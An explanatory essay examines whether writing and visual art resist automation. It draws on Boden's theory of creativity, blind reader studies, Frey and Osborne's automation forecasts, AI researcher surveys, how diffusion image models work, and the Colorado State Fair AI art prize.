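# Is creative work among the last to be automated? The evidence from writing and visual art

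## What it means for creative work to resist automation

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. Creative work, which includes imaginative writing and visual art as two of its main branches, is the making of new things that people value for how they read, look or sound. Many economists and AI researchers long expected it to be among the last kinds of work to be automated. Large language models and text-to-image models have since put that expectation in doubt. A large language model can write because it has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and a text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description.

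Computer-made pictures and writing have had a mixed reception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that galleries show computer-made pictures and that viewers find them appealing even before learning where they came from. In one of the experiments covered in *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025), general readers preferred machine-written texts to Shakespeare's. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that critics of machine-written fiction usually complain of clichés, purple prose, unnecessary explanations and a general "robovoice". Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reported that authors have lost publishing deals after being accused of using AI, and that new research suggests readers may be quite happy with machine prose.

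### Four different claims

The claim that creative work resists automation can mean four things. The first is that machines cannot produce good work. The second is that they can produce good work, but not original work. The third is that they can produce work that is both good and original, but readers and viewers still want work made by a person. The fourth is that writers and artists will keep earning a living even if the first three claims are false. People shift between these claims in argument, often without noticing, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

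Quality is the easiest to test, since judges can compare a machine's work with a person's without knowing which is which, but the result depends on whose work is chosen. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) repeats the AI researcher Seymour Papert's warning against the "superhuman human fallacy", the mistake of declaring AI a failure because it cannot match the heights of human achievement. Most people cannot match them either. A model that loses to a prize-winning novelist may still write a better story than the average person.

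Comparing two stories reveals much less about originality, because a story can look fresh to someone who hasn't seen the other fifty that the same model wrote. To judge originality, researchers need large samples of output and a way to check them against existing work. One measure, the Creativity Index, estimates how much of a text could be pieced together from snippets on the web, and gives higher scores when less of it could be. Professional authors scored 66.2 percent higher than language models in 2024, according to Marco and colleagues. Those models are now old, and the index is a narrow measure because a writer can tell a stale plot in fresh words.

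"New" is also ambiguous. Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* comparing sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves credit for imagination, although Shakespeare made the comparison first. A language model that made it would deserve less credit, since its training text almost certainly includes the play.

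*Bot or not* (2026), co-written by Deena Weisberg of Villanova University, tested whether people want a human author by varying what readers were told about a story's author separately from who really wrote it. Each of 1,498 adults read one story, by a person or by an AI system. The researchers told half of them that a human had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had. Readers rated the AI story as better and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings when they believed that the author was human. AI stories falsely labelled as human received the highest ratings, as The Star reported in *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). The experiment therefore counts against the claim that AI writes worse stories and supports the claim that readers want a human author. It measured only ratings, though, and readers who rate a story slightly lower because they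 think AI wrote it may still buy the book.

Experiments can't settle one part of the authorship claim. Some philosophers hold that nothing counts as creative unless an agent made it, and they could accept the results of every blind test without changing their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a captivating arrangement of stones on a beach. An observer who learned that wind and waves had put them there might still admire the pattern but would have to stop calling it creative. Katie Dancey-Downs takes a similar position on literary awards in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*.

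Automation's effect on creative workers' income has to be measured with sales figures, commissions and earnings surveys, and the quality of the work is a weaker guide to it than one might expect. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite research on programs that copy an artist's style. Artists can regard the results as failures while other people are willing to use them in place of the artists' own work. Dan Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* (2026), describes a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles that found signs of commercial pressure on independent authors, even though the books with marks of AI generation sold less well than human ones. Both findings can be true, because many poorly selling books may together draw readers away from other books. The sales comparison depends on the method for detecting AI text, and such methods make mistakes.

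### Tasks, occupations and assistance

Income also depends on how much of a job the machine can do. A task is one piece of work, such as drawing a book cover or drafting the blurb on the back. An occupation is the set of tasks someone does for a living. An illustrator reads the brief, discusses it with the client, sketches, draws, revises and sends the invoice, and a program that draws well automates only one of these tasks. The inventive part of the job can also be divided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits it into preparation, generating ideas, insight, evaluating the ideas and giving them outward form, so a program can generate ideas while a person decides which to keep.

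Much of the use of language models so far has been assistance of this sort. By late 2024, people were using them to help write between 10 and 24 percent of the text in areas such as job listings and UN press statements, according to research that Chakrabarty and Dhillon review. These figures don't measure job losses. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also cite a study of firms in which AI changed people's roles and skills without replacing them, and made the human share of the finished product harder to see.

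AI that only assists workers can still reduce employment. If a program lets one illustrator fill three times as many commissions, and publishers want no more pictures than before, two other illustrators lose work even though the program does not do anyone's whole job. The effect on employment therefore depends as much on how demand responds as on what the program can do. Estimates of "exposure", meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, leave out demand, so they are not forecasts of unemployment.

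### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable, and she distinguishes three ways of arriving at one.

Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Macbeth combines sleep and knitting when he speaks of sleep that "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care". Boden explains that the pairing works because the knitter is mending a torn sleeve, as sleep mends a worried mind. Her visual example is the collages of Kurt Schwitters, which combine scraps of everyday material in one picture.

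Exploratory creativity stays within a style that a culture already accepts. The style's rules, mostly unspoken, allow far more works than anyone has yet made. A poet who writes another sonnet is exploring, and so is a painter who paints another Impressionist landscape. Boden compares this to turning off a motorway onto a small road that was always on the map but that the driver had never noticed.

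Transformational creativity changes the rules of a style, making possible works that the old rules excluded. Classical portraiture shows a face from a single viewpoint, so a face in profile has one eye. Cubism dropped that convention. In an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas website, Boden gives the example of Picasso's *The Weeping Woman* (1937), who has two eyes on the same side of her face. For literature, she suggests a poet who starts from the limerick and introduces blank verse, giving up the rhymes and bouncing rhythm that define the form.

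People who deny that machines can be original often seem to have transformation in mind, which is a demanding standard. In the interview *A Polymath at Play* (2014), Boden guessed offhand that 97 percent of what professional artists and scientists produce, "maybe more", is exploratory. If that is roughly right, a machine that could only explore would still compete with nearly everything working artists do.

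The line between exploring and transforming is not sharp, either. Any change to a rule, however trivial, permits something that the old rule forbade, and Boden concedes that somebody has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental. The computer scientist Alan Bundy used rugby to illustrate the problem in a comment on her essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010). Players explore what the rules allow, while the sport's governing board changes the rules, but the board is itself exploring a larger space of possible rules. Boden's reply to such objections is that exploration leaves the original rules of a style alone and transformation does not. This keeps the definition intact but does not help a critic decide whether a particular novel has transformed the novel as a form.

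In 2009, Margaret Boden thought, counterintuitively, that combining familiar ideas would be the hardest kind of creativity for computers, because an apt combination draws on the enormous store of associations that any adult has. Programs had done better at exploring an existing style. AARON, a program by the artist Harold Cohen, was already making drawings that major galleries exhibited. Programs could even transform a style by making random changes to their own rules, but judging the results was difficult because nobody could state aesthetic values clearly enough to program them.

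Language models have since acquired something like the missing store of associations by training on so much text. Researchers still use Boden's scheme to study them, as in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025). *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) criticises the scheme for centring on a human creator. It argues that academics keep such models of creativity partly as a "coping mechanism", because the vocabulary lets them classify a machine's output as sophisticated search and so deny that it is creative. That may be true of some academics who use the scheme, but its three kinds of creativity can still describe a finished poem or picture, whether a person or a machine made it.

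### How a language model learns to write

Developers first train a base model. They give it a passage of text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust its internal numbers slightly to make the real continuation more probable. After a huge number of repetitions, it can continue almost any text, including recipes, sonnets and forum arguments. It has no special tendency to write well. If it is given a bad opening paragraph, it will probably write a bad second one, because that is what usually follows.

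Preference tuning turns the base model into an assistant. People compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they favour more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference tuning partly gets around Boden's obstacle, since nobody has to define a good paragraph if enough people will pick the better of two. But the model learns the taste of the people who chose, and its output may become less varied. Marco and colleagues cite work in which such tuning lowered the Creativity Index by about 30 percent.

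A user who wants a model to write differently can prompt it, which means giving it instructions and examples without changing its internal numbers. Fine-tuning changes those numbers by training the existing model on a chosen set of texts, such as all of one author's books. (Preference tuning is technically a form of fine-tuning, but "fine-tuning" on its own usually has this narrower sense.) Fine-tuning takes more computing and more material than prompting. Readers can easily miss this difference in headlines about "AI writing". If a prompted chatbot writes a poor story, the same model might still write a better one after fine-tuning.

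### How a blind test works

In a blind pairwise test, a judge reads two works without knowing who or what made them and chooses one. Chakrabarty and Dhillon gave three language models and 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of master's programmes in creative writing, the same assignment, which was to write a passage of 200 to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. Judges then compared a human passage with a machine passage, once for quality and once for faithfulness to the author's style, and explained each choice in a few sentences. Hiding the source prevents the label effect that *Bot or not* measured from influencing the judges. Asking for a choice instead of a score avoids the problem that one reader's seven out of ten may be another reader's five.

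If judges had no preference, each side would win about half the time. Researchers often report departures from this even split as an odds ratio, which is one set of odds divided by another. Suppose experts choose the machine's passage in 20 pairs out of 100, and general readers choose it in 50. The experts' odds of choosing it are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the general readers' odds are 50 to 50, or 1. The odds ratio is 0.25 divided by 1, or 0.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that the groups did not differ.

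Researchers test expert readers and general readers separately because the two groups look for different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon used their 28 writers as the expert judges and recruited 131 members of the public online. When the models had worked from prompting alone, the experts mostly chose the human passages, while the public preferred the machine's. Averaging all the judgments together could have hidden this disagreement, since the public judges far outnumbered the experts. In explaining their choices, general readers mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, and whether the imagery and syntax served the meaning.

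Marco and colleagues found a similar division statistically. They took 1,471 stories and 101 readers' judgements of them from five earlier datasets, measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length and range of vocabulary, and identified which features best predicted each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two clusters. One, mainly non-experts, gave most weight to readability and richness of language, while the other, mainly experts, cared more about how themes developed and how emotion rose and fell over the story.

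This helps to explain why earlier studies disagree. Among the six that Marco and colleagues tabulate, AI came out ahead in both that used average readers as judges and behind in both that used literary experts. The judges' expertise may account for this pattern, but so may the strength of the human writers. Both expert panels compared the models with professional writers, while one of the general-reader studies used average writers. The expert panels also had only six and seven readers, and they judged models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation.

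Whether experts or the general public are the better judges depends on the purpose. Critics and editors decide much of a book's literary standing, and the public decides most of its sales, so a model's books could keep failing to impress experts and still take a large share of the market.

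## The forecasts that placed creative work near the end

The best-known forecast of which jobs computers would take is the Oxford paper *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne 2013). It estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation and placed writers and painters near the low-risk end of its ranking.

Economists had mostly expected computers to take over routine work, meaning tasks that follow well-defined procedures. Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had removed that limit, because programs could now learn patterns from data instead of following written rules. They argued that, given enough data, computers could already do almost any task that didn't involve one of three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, such as handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered room; creative intelligence; and social intelligence, which covers negotiating, persuading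 and caring for people.

### From 70 jobs to 702

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They read each job's description and marked it 1 if they thought existing technology, with plenty of data, could handle every task in it, and 0 if not. Cashiers, taxi drivers and technical writers got a 1, while surgeons, lawyers and fashion designers got a 0.

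Frey and Osborne then described jobs in numbers using O\*NET, a database run for the US Department of Labor that rates how much of various abilities each occupation requires. They picked nine ratings to represent the bottlenecks. Two stood for creative intelligence: originality, which O\*NET defines as coming up with unusual or clever ideas, and knowledge of the fine arts.

They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It works out a score *f* for each job from the nine ratings and converts the score into a probability:

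P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a score of 3 gives about 95 percent, and a score of −3 gives about 5 percent. To check the classifier, they trained it on half of the 70 jobs, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this with a hundred random splits. It averaged 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

That is a good result, but it measures agreement with the researchers' own labels. If they had misjudged what computers would soon be able to do, the classifier would have learned the same mistake. It did depart from their labels in some cases, though, giving waiters a 94 percent probability of automation when the researchers had labelled them as safe.

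Finally, they ran the classifier on all 702 occupations for which they had ratings.

| Occupation | Probability of automation | Label given by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | None |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 4.2% | None |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% | None |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | None |
| Technical writers | 89% | Automatable |
| Telemarketers | 99% | None |

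The prediction that novelists were safe came from the classifier, based on the nine ratings, and not from a direct judgement by Frey and Osborne. Jobs that demanded a lot of originality tended to be labelled 0 in the data used to train it. Technical writers also write for a living, but their 89 percent started from a human judgement that computers could do the whole job.

The 3.8 percent is the estimated chance that computers could do the entire occupation, not the share of writers who would lose their jobs. Frey and Osborne left the period unspecified, but suggested "perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many jobs would be lost, and they left out wages, regulation and the automation of single tasks within a job.

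Frey and Osborne read their probabilities as a rough timeline. Transport, office and factory jobs would go in a first wave. Progress would then slow, and a second wave would begin only once engineers overcame the creative and social bottlenecks. Frey and Osborne advised workers who wanted to stay ahead to acquire creative and social skills.

### Why creativity looked hard to program

Frey and Osborne took their account of creativity from Boden, who held that a creative idea must be both new and valuable. Like Boden, they thought the difficulty was value, because someone would have to state human creative values clearly enough to write them into code. They thought newness was a minor obstacle, since the program AARON had already produced thousands of drawings and the composer David Cope's program EMI wrote music in the style of particular composers.

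They doubted that anyone could do this. Even if someone did, they argued, people would still disagree about whether the program's output was creative, because values change over time and differ between cultures. They concluded that, without an engineering solution, highly creative occupations were unlikely to be automated "in the next decades".

The argument is weak where it assumes that somebody has to state the values, since preference tuning lets a model learn them from people's choices. Frey and Osborne had taken a similar approach themselves. They had no formula for what makes a job automatable, so they labelled 70 examples and let a program generalise from them. They also suggested that algorithms might one day learn from large databases of code to write software to a person's specification, but they did not suggest the same for large collections of novels.

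### The Nesta follow-up

Two years later, Frey and Osborne looked at creative work specifically, with Hasan Bakhshi of Nesta, a British innovation charity. In *Creativity vs. Robots* (Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne, 2015), they trained a second classifier on 120 labelled jobs, this time to estimate whether an occupation was creative. The 59 creative jobs came from a list the British government used to measure its creative industries, and they chose the other 61 as examples of uncreative work.

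They counted a job as highly creative if the classifier gave it more than a 70 percent chance of being creative. By that measure, 21 percent of US employment was highly creative, and 86 percent of the workers in that group were at low or no risk of automation. The British figures were 24 and 87 percent. "Creative" covered any use of imagination or original ideas to make something, so the category included IT specialists and public relations staff as well as artists.

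The 86 percent figure adds little independent evidence to the original forecast, although Bakhshi and colleagues wrote that their results "strongly confirm the intuition" that creative jobs are safer. They took the automation risks from the 2013 study, whose classifier had already used originality and fine arts as signs that a job was hard to automate. Their new classifier used the same database to decide which jobs were creative, so much of the overlap between "creative" and "safe" was built in.

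### When would AI write a bestseller?

Surveys of AI researchers have repeatedly asked when a machine could write a New York Times bestseller. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Each was asked about only a few of the 32 milestones, so only 27 answered the bestseller question. Together they gave a 50% chance that it would be feasible within 33 years, by 2049. The survey's forecasts placed only two milestones later: matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, and routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals.

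Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) repeated the survey in late 2019 with a new group of researchers, whose forecast for the bestseller was 2034. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress*, lists the forecast from the 2016 survey as 2059, ten years later than the date in the first paper.

Both 2016 dates come from the same answers. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they put the chance at 10, 50 and 90 percent. Both teams fitted a smooth rising curve to each person's points, but they combined the curves differently. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and found the year when the average reached 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues took the median of each of the two numbers that define a curve's shape and drew one curve from those medians.

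Choosing between averages and medians can shift a forecast date by years. Suppose three people put the chance of an AI bestseller by 2049 at 100, 40 and 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, so averaging gives 2049. The middle person has only reached 40 percent, so a method based on medians will tend to give a later year. Zhang and colleagues preferred medians partly because extreme answers distort them less. In the 2019 survey, 17 people named a year for an even chance of a bestseller, and one said it would take 1,000 years. That answer pulled the average wait up to 73 years, while the median was 15.

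| Survey | Who combined the answers | What the question asked | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | When it would be feasible | 2049 |
| 2016 | Zhang and colleagues | When it would be feasible | 2059 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | When someone would do it and make it public | 2034 |

The fair comparison is therefore between 2059 and 2034, a drop of 25 years. The 2019 question also set a stricter standard, because someone had to have reached the milestone. In 2016 it was enough that a top laboratory could reach it within a year of deciding to try. The stricter standard should have made the forecast date later, which makes the drop more striking.

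The estimates are still weakly supported. Only 35 people answered the bestseller question in 2019, and when Zhang and colleagues tested the milestones one by one, the change in the bestseller forecast was not statistically significant. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, which were closer than in the earlier survey: 1, 5 and 10 years ahead instead of 10, 20 and 50. The typical answer for ten years ahead was 20 percent, so estimating when the chance would reach 50 percent meant extending the curve beyond the dates they were asked about.

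Researchers were asked the question again in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. It lists six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years. Writing a bestseller is not among them, so its forecast date was 2033 or earlier. Across the 32 tasks included in both rounds, the forecast dates became only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, so most of the bestseller's drop from 2049 had probably happened by 2022.

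### Songs, laundry and wiring

In 2016 the researchers expected AI to manage some creative tasks much sooner than others. They forecast a song good enough for the US Top 40 in about 11 years, some two decades before the bestseller. They expected a two-legged robot that could beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets to take about as long as the song. They expected other physical tasks sooner, with assembling any LEGO set taking 8.4 years and folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant taking 5.6 years.

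By 2019 the order was less clear. Among respondents who estimated when AI would have an even chance of doing each task, the median for the hit song had fallen from 10 years to 5.5, while the median for folding laundry had risen from 5.5 years to 10. The other half of the sample, who gave probabilities for fixed dates, still thought laundry more likely within ten years, at 80 percent compared with 60 percent for the song. Each of these groups had only 11 to 19 people, so neither ordering is strong evidence.

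The 2023 answers are more reliable because about 250 people considered each task. They gave AI at least an even chance of producing, by 2028, a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician. They expected it to be 17 years before robots could install the electrical wiring in a new house, well after AI could write a bestselling novel.

Some AI researchers still held the old view, however. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be fully automated. Jobs in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media came fifth, with 39 mentions. Computing and mathematical jobs, which are close to the researchers' own field, came first with 91.

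There are reasons not to rely too heavily on any of these dates. AI researchers don't necessarily know what sells books. Their answers also depend on the wording of the question. In 2023 they gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't give an even chance that machines could do every occupation until 2116, although the two questions are nearly the same. They have also sometimes been too cautious about individual milestones. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 group gave an even chance that AI would beat professional testers at all Atari games by late 2033. Google DeepMind announced a system that passed the human benchmark on those games in March 2020.

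### Altman's reversal and the exposure studies

Sam Altman's views changed in the same direction. In a 2014 blog post, before he co-founded OpenAI, he suggested that if nobody worked out how to make computers creative, people and machines would have a natural division of labour. By 2022 some people were arguing that artists would be replaced before programmers. In 2023 Altman, by then running OpenAI, admitted that creativity had been easier for AI than people had thought. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but his admission also cast doubt on the division he had suggested in 2014.

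When labour researchers began to measure exposure to language models, writers moved from near the bottom of the rankings to near the top. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had human raters judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality of the work. Poets, lyricists and creative writers came third among all occupations, with about 69 percent of their tasks exposed. When the researchers also counted software that developers could build around the models, writers and authors reached 100 percent, the same as tax preparers, whom Frey and Osborne had rated 99 percent automatable.

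Those scores were judgements about what a model might do. *Working with AI* (2025), by Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, instead ranked occupations by how applicable AI was to their work, based on what people did in 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot. Writers and authors ranked fifth. Dredge operators ranked near the bottom, although the 2013 forecast had given them a 92 percent chance of automation.

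The contrast is partly a matter of definition. Frey and Osborne considered all computer-controlled equipment, including robots, whereas these studies covered only language models, which cannot operate a dredger. Frey and Osborne also asked whether a machine could do the whole job, which an exposure score does not measure. Still, the exposure studies undermine the reason for the original forecast, which was that software would struggle with creative tasks.

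### What the original forecast got right

Frey and Osborne revisited their forecast in 2023 in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, arguing that generative AI mostly recombines existing work and rarely makes conceptual leaps. On this view, AI can do what Boden calls combination and much of what she calls exploration, but transformation still depends on people.

That claim is plausible as a description of the models of 2023, but much weaker as a reason to think creative jobs are safe. Boden estimates that very little professional work depends on a conceptual leap, and a publisher doesn't need one for a competent romance novel or a pleasant book cover.

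Parts of the 2013 paper hold up. Frey and Osborne were right that producing something new is easy for a computer, that judging it is harder, and that people would keep disagreeing about value, as the split between expert and general readers shows. They also expected perception and manipulation to remain difficult, and the 17-year estimate for wiring a house suggests that AI researchers still agreed a decade later.

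Their main mistake was to expect computers to take over most transport, office and factory work in a first wave and creative tasks only in a second. Language models could draft stories long before that first wave was complete. Their narrower claim was that computers would not take over writing and art as whole occupations within a decade or two, a period that ends in about 2033.

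## Image generators after 2022 and the argument that art goes first

Text-to-image models such as DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which became public in 2022, upset expectations about which work machines would take over first. Anyone could type a few words and get a detailed picture in seconds. Within months, one of these pictures had won a prize, and a group of investors was arguing that artists would be replaced long before programmers.

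### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of these systems are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random pixel noise and refines it repeatedly, with the text prompt guiding every step (Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues, 2025, *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*).

Training comes first. Developers take a captioned image and mix it with random noise, which looks like the static on an old television:

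noisy image = √a × original image + √(1 − a) × noise

The number *a* sets the mixture of image and noise. At 0.99 the image is nearly untouched, and at 0.01 hardly any of it is visible. A neural network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the noise. Another network has already converted the caption into numbers. The developers compare the prediction with the noise they added and adjust the network slightly to reduce the error. Captions help because it is easier to separate a half-hidden dog from the noise if you know it is there, so after a huge number of rounds the network has learned which shapes and colours go with which words.

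To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and a caption, such as "a lighthouse in a storm". The network predicts the noise as though there were a picture of a lighthouse underneath. The program removes part of the predicted noise, passes the result back to the network and repeats this, typically a few dozen times. Broad areas of light and dark take shape first, then objects, then texture.

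Most systems also exaggerate the caption's influence. At each step the network makes one prediction with the caption and one without it, and the program combines them:

guided prediction = without caption + w × (with caption − without caption)

If the two predictions for some point are 0.3 and 0.2, and *w* is 7, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7 × 0.1, or 0.9. A higher *w* makes the picture follow the caption more closely but reduces variety.

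At every step the network takes in the whole grid and makes a prediction for every point in it. The reflection in the water can therefore adjust to the lighthouse, and the lighthouse to the reflection, while both are still blurs. A language model adds one piece of text at a time and does not normally go back, which matters a great deal over the length of a novel. (Some image models work more like language models. OpenAI described the generator it added to GPT-4o in 2025 as one that builds a picture in sequence.)

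The starting noise is different on every run, so the same sentence gives a different picture. Users can ask for many versions and keep the best, but they can't fully control what they get.

### The Colorado State Fair

In the summer of 2022, Jason Allen, who ran a tabletop game company, entered *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* in the Colorado State Fair's annual art competition. He had generated the picture with Midjourney and had a local shop print it on canvas. It won the division for emerging digital artists, which came with a blue ribbon and $300 (Roose, 2022, *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren’t Happy*).

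Allen wanted a picture of a Victorian-style woman in a frilly dress and a space helmet. He spent more than 80 hours refining his prompts and produced 900 images, according to Hyperallergic's *AI Beats Out Human Artists at Art Competition*. He later said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned a grid of four images, and he could pick one and ask for four variations on it. (624 grids would hold about 2,500 images, so the two figures must measure different things.) He then corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the result with another AI program. The prompt count and the description of his process come from the US Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court filing in a later dispute with Allen.

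Allen had submitted the work under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", and a spokeswoman for the state agency that oversees the fair told Roose that this was adequate disclosure. The two judges did not know Midjourney was an AI program, but both said afterwards that they would have given the work first prize anyway. One of them, the artist and writer Dagny McKinley, told Hyperallergic that the story in the picture was among the first things that drew her to it.

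The fair had accidentally run a very small blind test, with two judges and one winning picture in a division for newcomers. The result suggests that a person who spent 80 hours working with Midjourney could beat other entrants at a state fair, but it is little evidence of what the program would have produced without that effort.

Many artists were furious when Allen posted about his win. Some said he was claiming credit for work he had not done, and others objected that companies had trained the models on living artists' pictures. Allen told Roose, "Art is dead, dude. It's over. A.I. won. Humans lost." The following year, the fair began requiring entrants to disclose any use of AI, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* reported.

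Allen also applied to register copyright in the picture. The Copyright Office offered to register his own edits if he gave up any claim to the Midjourney image underneath, but he refused and eventually sued the Office. In its filing, the Office compares him to a collector who gives an artist general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one. It argues that Allen could only accept or reject each image whole, and that nothing suggests his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. The lawsuit was still pending in May 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

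### The investors' argument

In November 2022, four members of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that AI would replace artists long before it replaced programmers. *Art Isn't Dead, It's Just Machine-Generated* (Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) bases this claim mainly on error tolerance, meaning how far work can depart from what was intended and still be usable.

One wrong line may crash a program or let in an attacker, so someone has to check generated code. Appenzeller and colleagues thought that checking took nearly as much effort as writing. They cited a study in which 40 percent of AI-generated programs had security flaws in situations chosen for their high risk. They estimated that GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, at most doubled productivity, a gain similar to those from earlier improvements in programming languages.

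Pictures rarely have to be correct in this way. An illustration may still be usable if its clouds aren't the ones the client imagined. Image models also produced a finished picture, whereas a code assistant produced fragments that a programmer had to review, edit and test. For a basic image, a user could type a prompt and choose from a dozen results in under a minute.

Appenzeller retrained an existing model on a few dozen photographs of himself for about $0.50 of computing, and each new picture then cost about $0.001. The investors compared that cost per picture with a hypothetical person who makes a custom picture in an hour for $10, and concluded that the model was 10,000 times cheaper.

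That comparison leaves out the time a person spends choosing the picture. At the same $10 an hour, a minute of choosing costs about 17 cents, which makes the machine about 60 times cheaper. This is still a large saving, but it shrinks quickly if the user is hard to please. At that rate, Allen's 80 hours would have cost $800, more than his $300 prize. How much error is acceptable depends on the use as much as on the medium. A blogger who needs a pleasant picture for the top of a page can take the first good result, while someone who wants a particular woman in a particular helmet may go through hundreds.

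Appenzeller and colleagues also suggested that recombining existing art might be enough for most practical purposes, since the film and music industries already sell plenty of imitations. They doubted that old software contained everything needed to build new software. Their point about art fits Boden's guess that nearly all professional art explores existing styles. Their point about software is less convincing, because much commercial software also consists of familiar parts, such as login pages, forms and databases.

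The firm invests in technology companies, so it had a commercial interest in the conclusion. In the essay, it tells founders that generative AI is "strictly a positive tool for extending the reach of software". That interest is a reason to check its numbers, although the argument about errors doesn't depend on who makes it.

### What happened to programming

The forecast about programmers now looks wrong. In 2022 Copilot completed lines and short functions. By 2026 coding agents could take an assignment in plain English, change files across a project, run the program, read the error messages and try again. They could complete assignments that would take a skilled programmer a day.

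The need for correctness can also help automate programming, though the investors had treated it purely as an obstacle. A computer can do much of the checking by running a program against a set of tests in seconds, and the result is usually clear. An agent can use failed tests to fix its own mistakes, and developers can train a model by rewarding it whenever its code passes. Illustration has no such test, so to improve a model's drawing, developers have to collect people's preferences, which cost more to gather and conflict with one another.

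Automatic tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for, and a program can pass all of them without doing what the client wanted, so people still review code. So the investors were right that machines would produce finished pictures before finished software, but wrong to expect a long gap. Many AI researchers were still making a similar mistake in the 2023 survey, when they expected computing jobs to be among the last to be automated. Neither programming nor illustration has disappeared as an occupation.

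### Telling machine pictures from human ones

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran the largest blind test of AI art in late 2024. He showed readers 50 pictures, ranging from Renaissance panels to digital illustration, and asked whether a person or an AI had made each one. AI had made 26 of them. *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a median score of 60 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

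Alexander had made the test hard on purpose. He excluded AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands and mostly avoided DALL-E's glossy "house style", which readers would have recognised. He also excluded obviously human works, such as those with complicated wrestling poses. The test therefore measured whether people could recognise carefully selected AI art from subtle differences in style and quality, not whether they could spot the average AI image online.

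AI also made six of the ten pictures that respondents most often named as their favourite, including the top two. But more than half of the pictures in the test were AI-made. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the answers of the 11,123 participants and found that AI pictures made up 55.6 percent of favourites and 52.2 percent of the other pictures those respondents judged. This suggests that people liked AI and human pictures about equally.

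The main finding is that respondents judged their own favourite picture to be human work 76.6 percent of the time, while other people said the same of those pictures only 54.6 percent of the time. The gap was nearly identical whether a person or AI had made the favourite. Even among the respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 percent chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80 percent of those believed that a person had made it. The data can't show whether people assume that a human made the pictures they already like, or like a picture more because they think a human made it.

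There are two good objections to treating such results as proof of quality. In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, the game designer Frank Lantz reports the objection that most AI pictures are kitsch, and that people like kitsch. The economist Scott Sumner makes the other in *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*. Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers fooled the experts of their day, yet Sumner, who calls himself a mediocre critic, finds them easy to spot now. Viewers may also get better at seeing what is wrong with AI pictures, though the models are changing quickly too.

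#### Artists and other viewers

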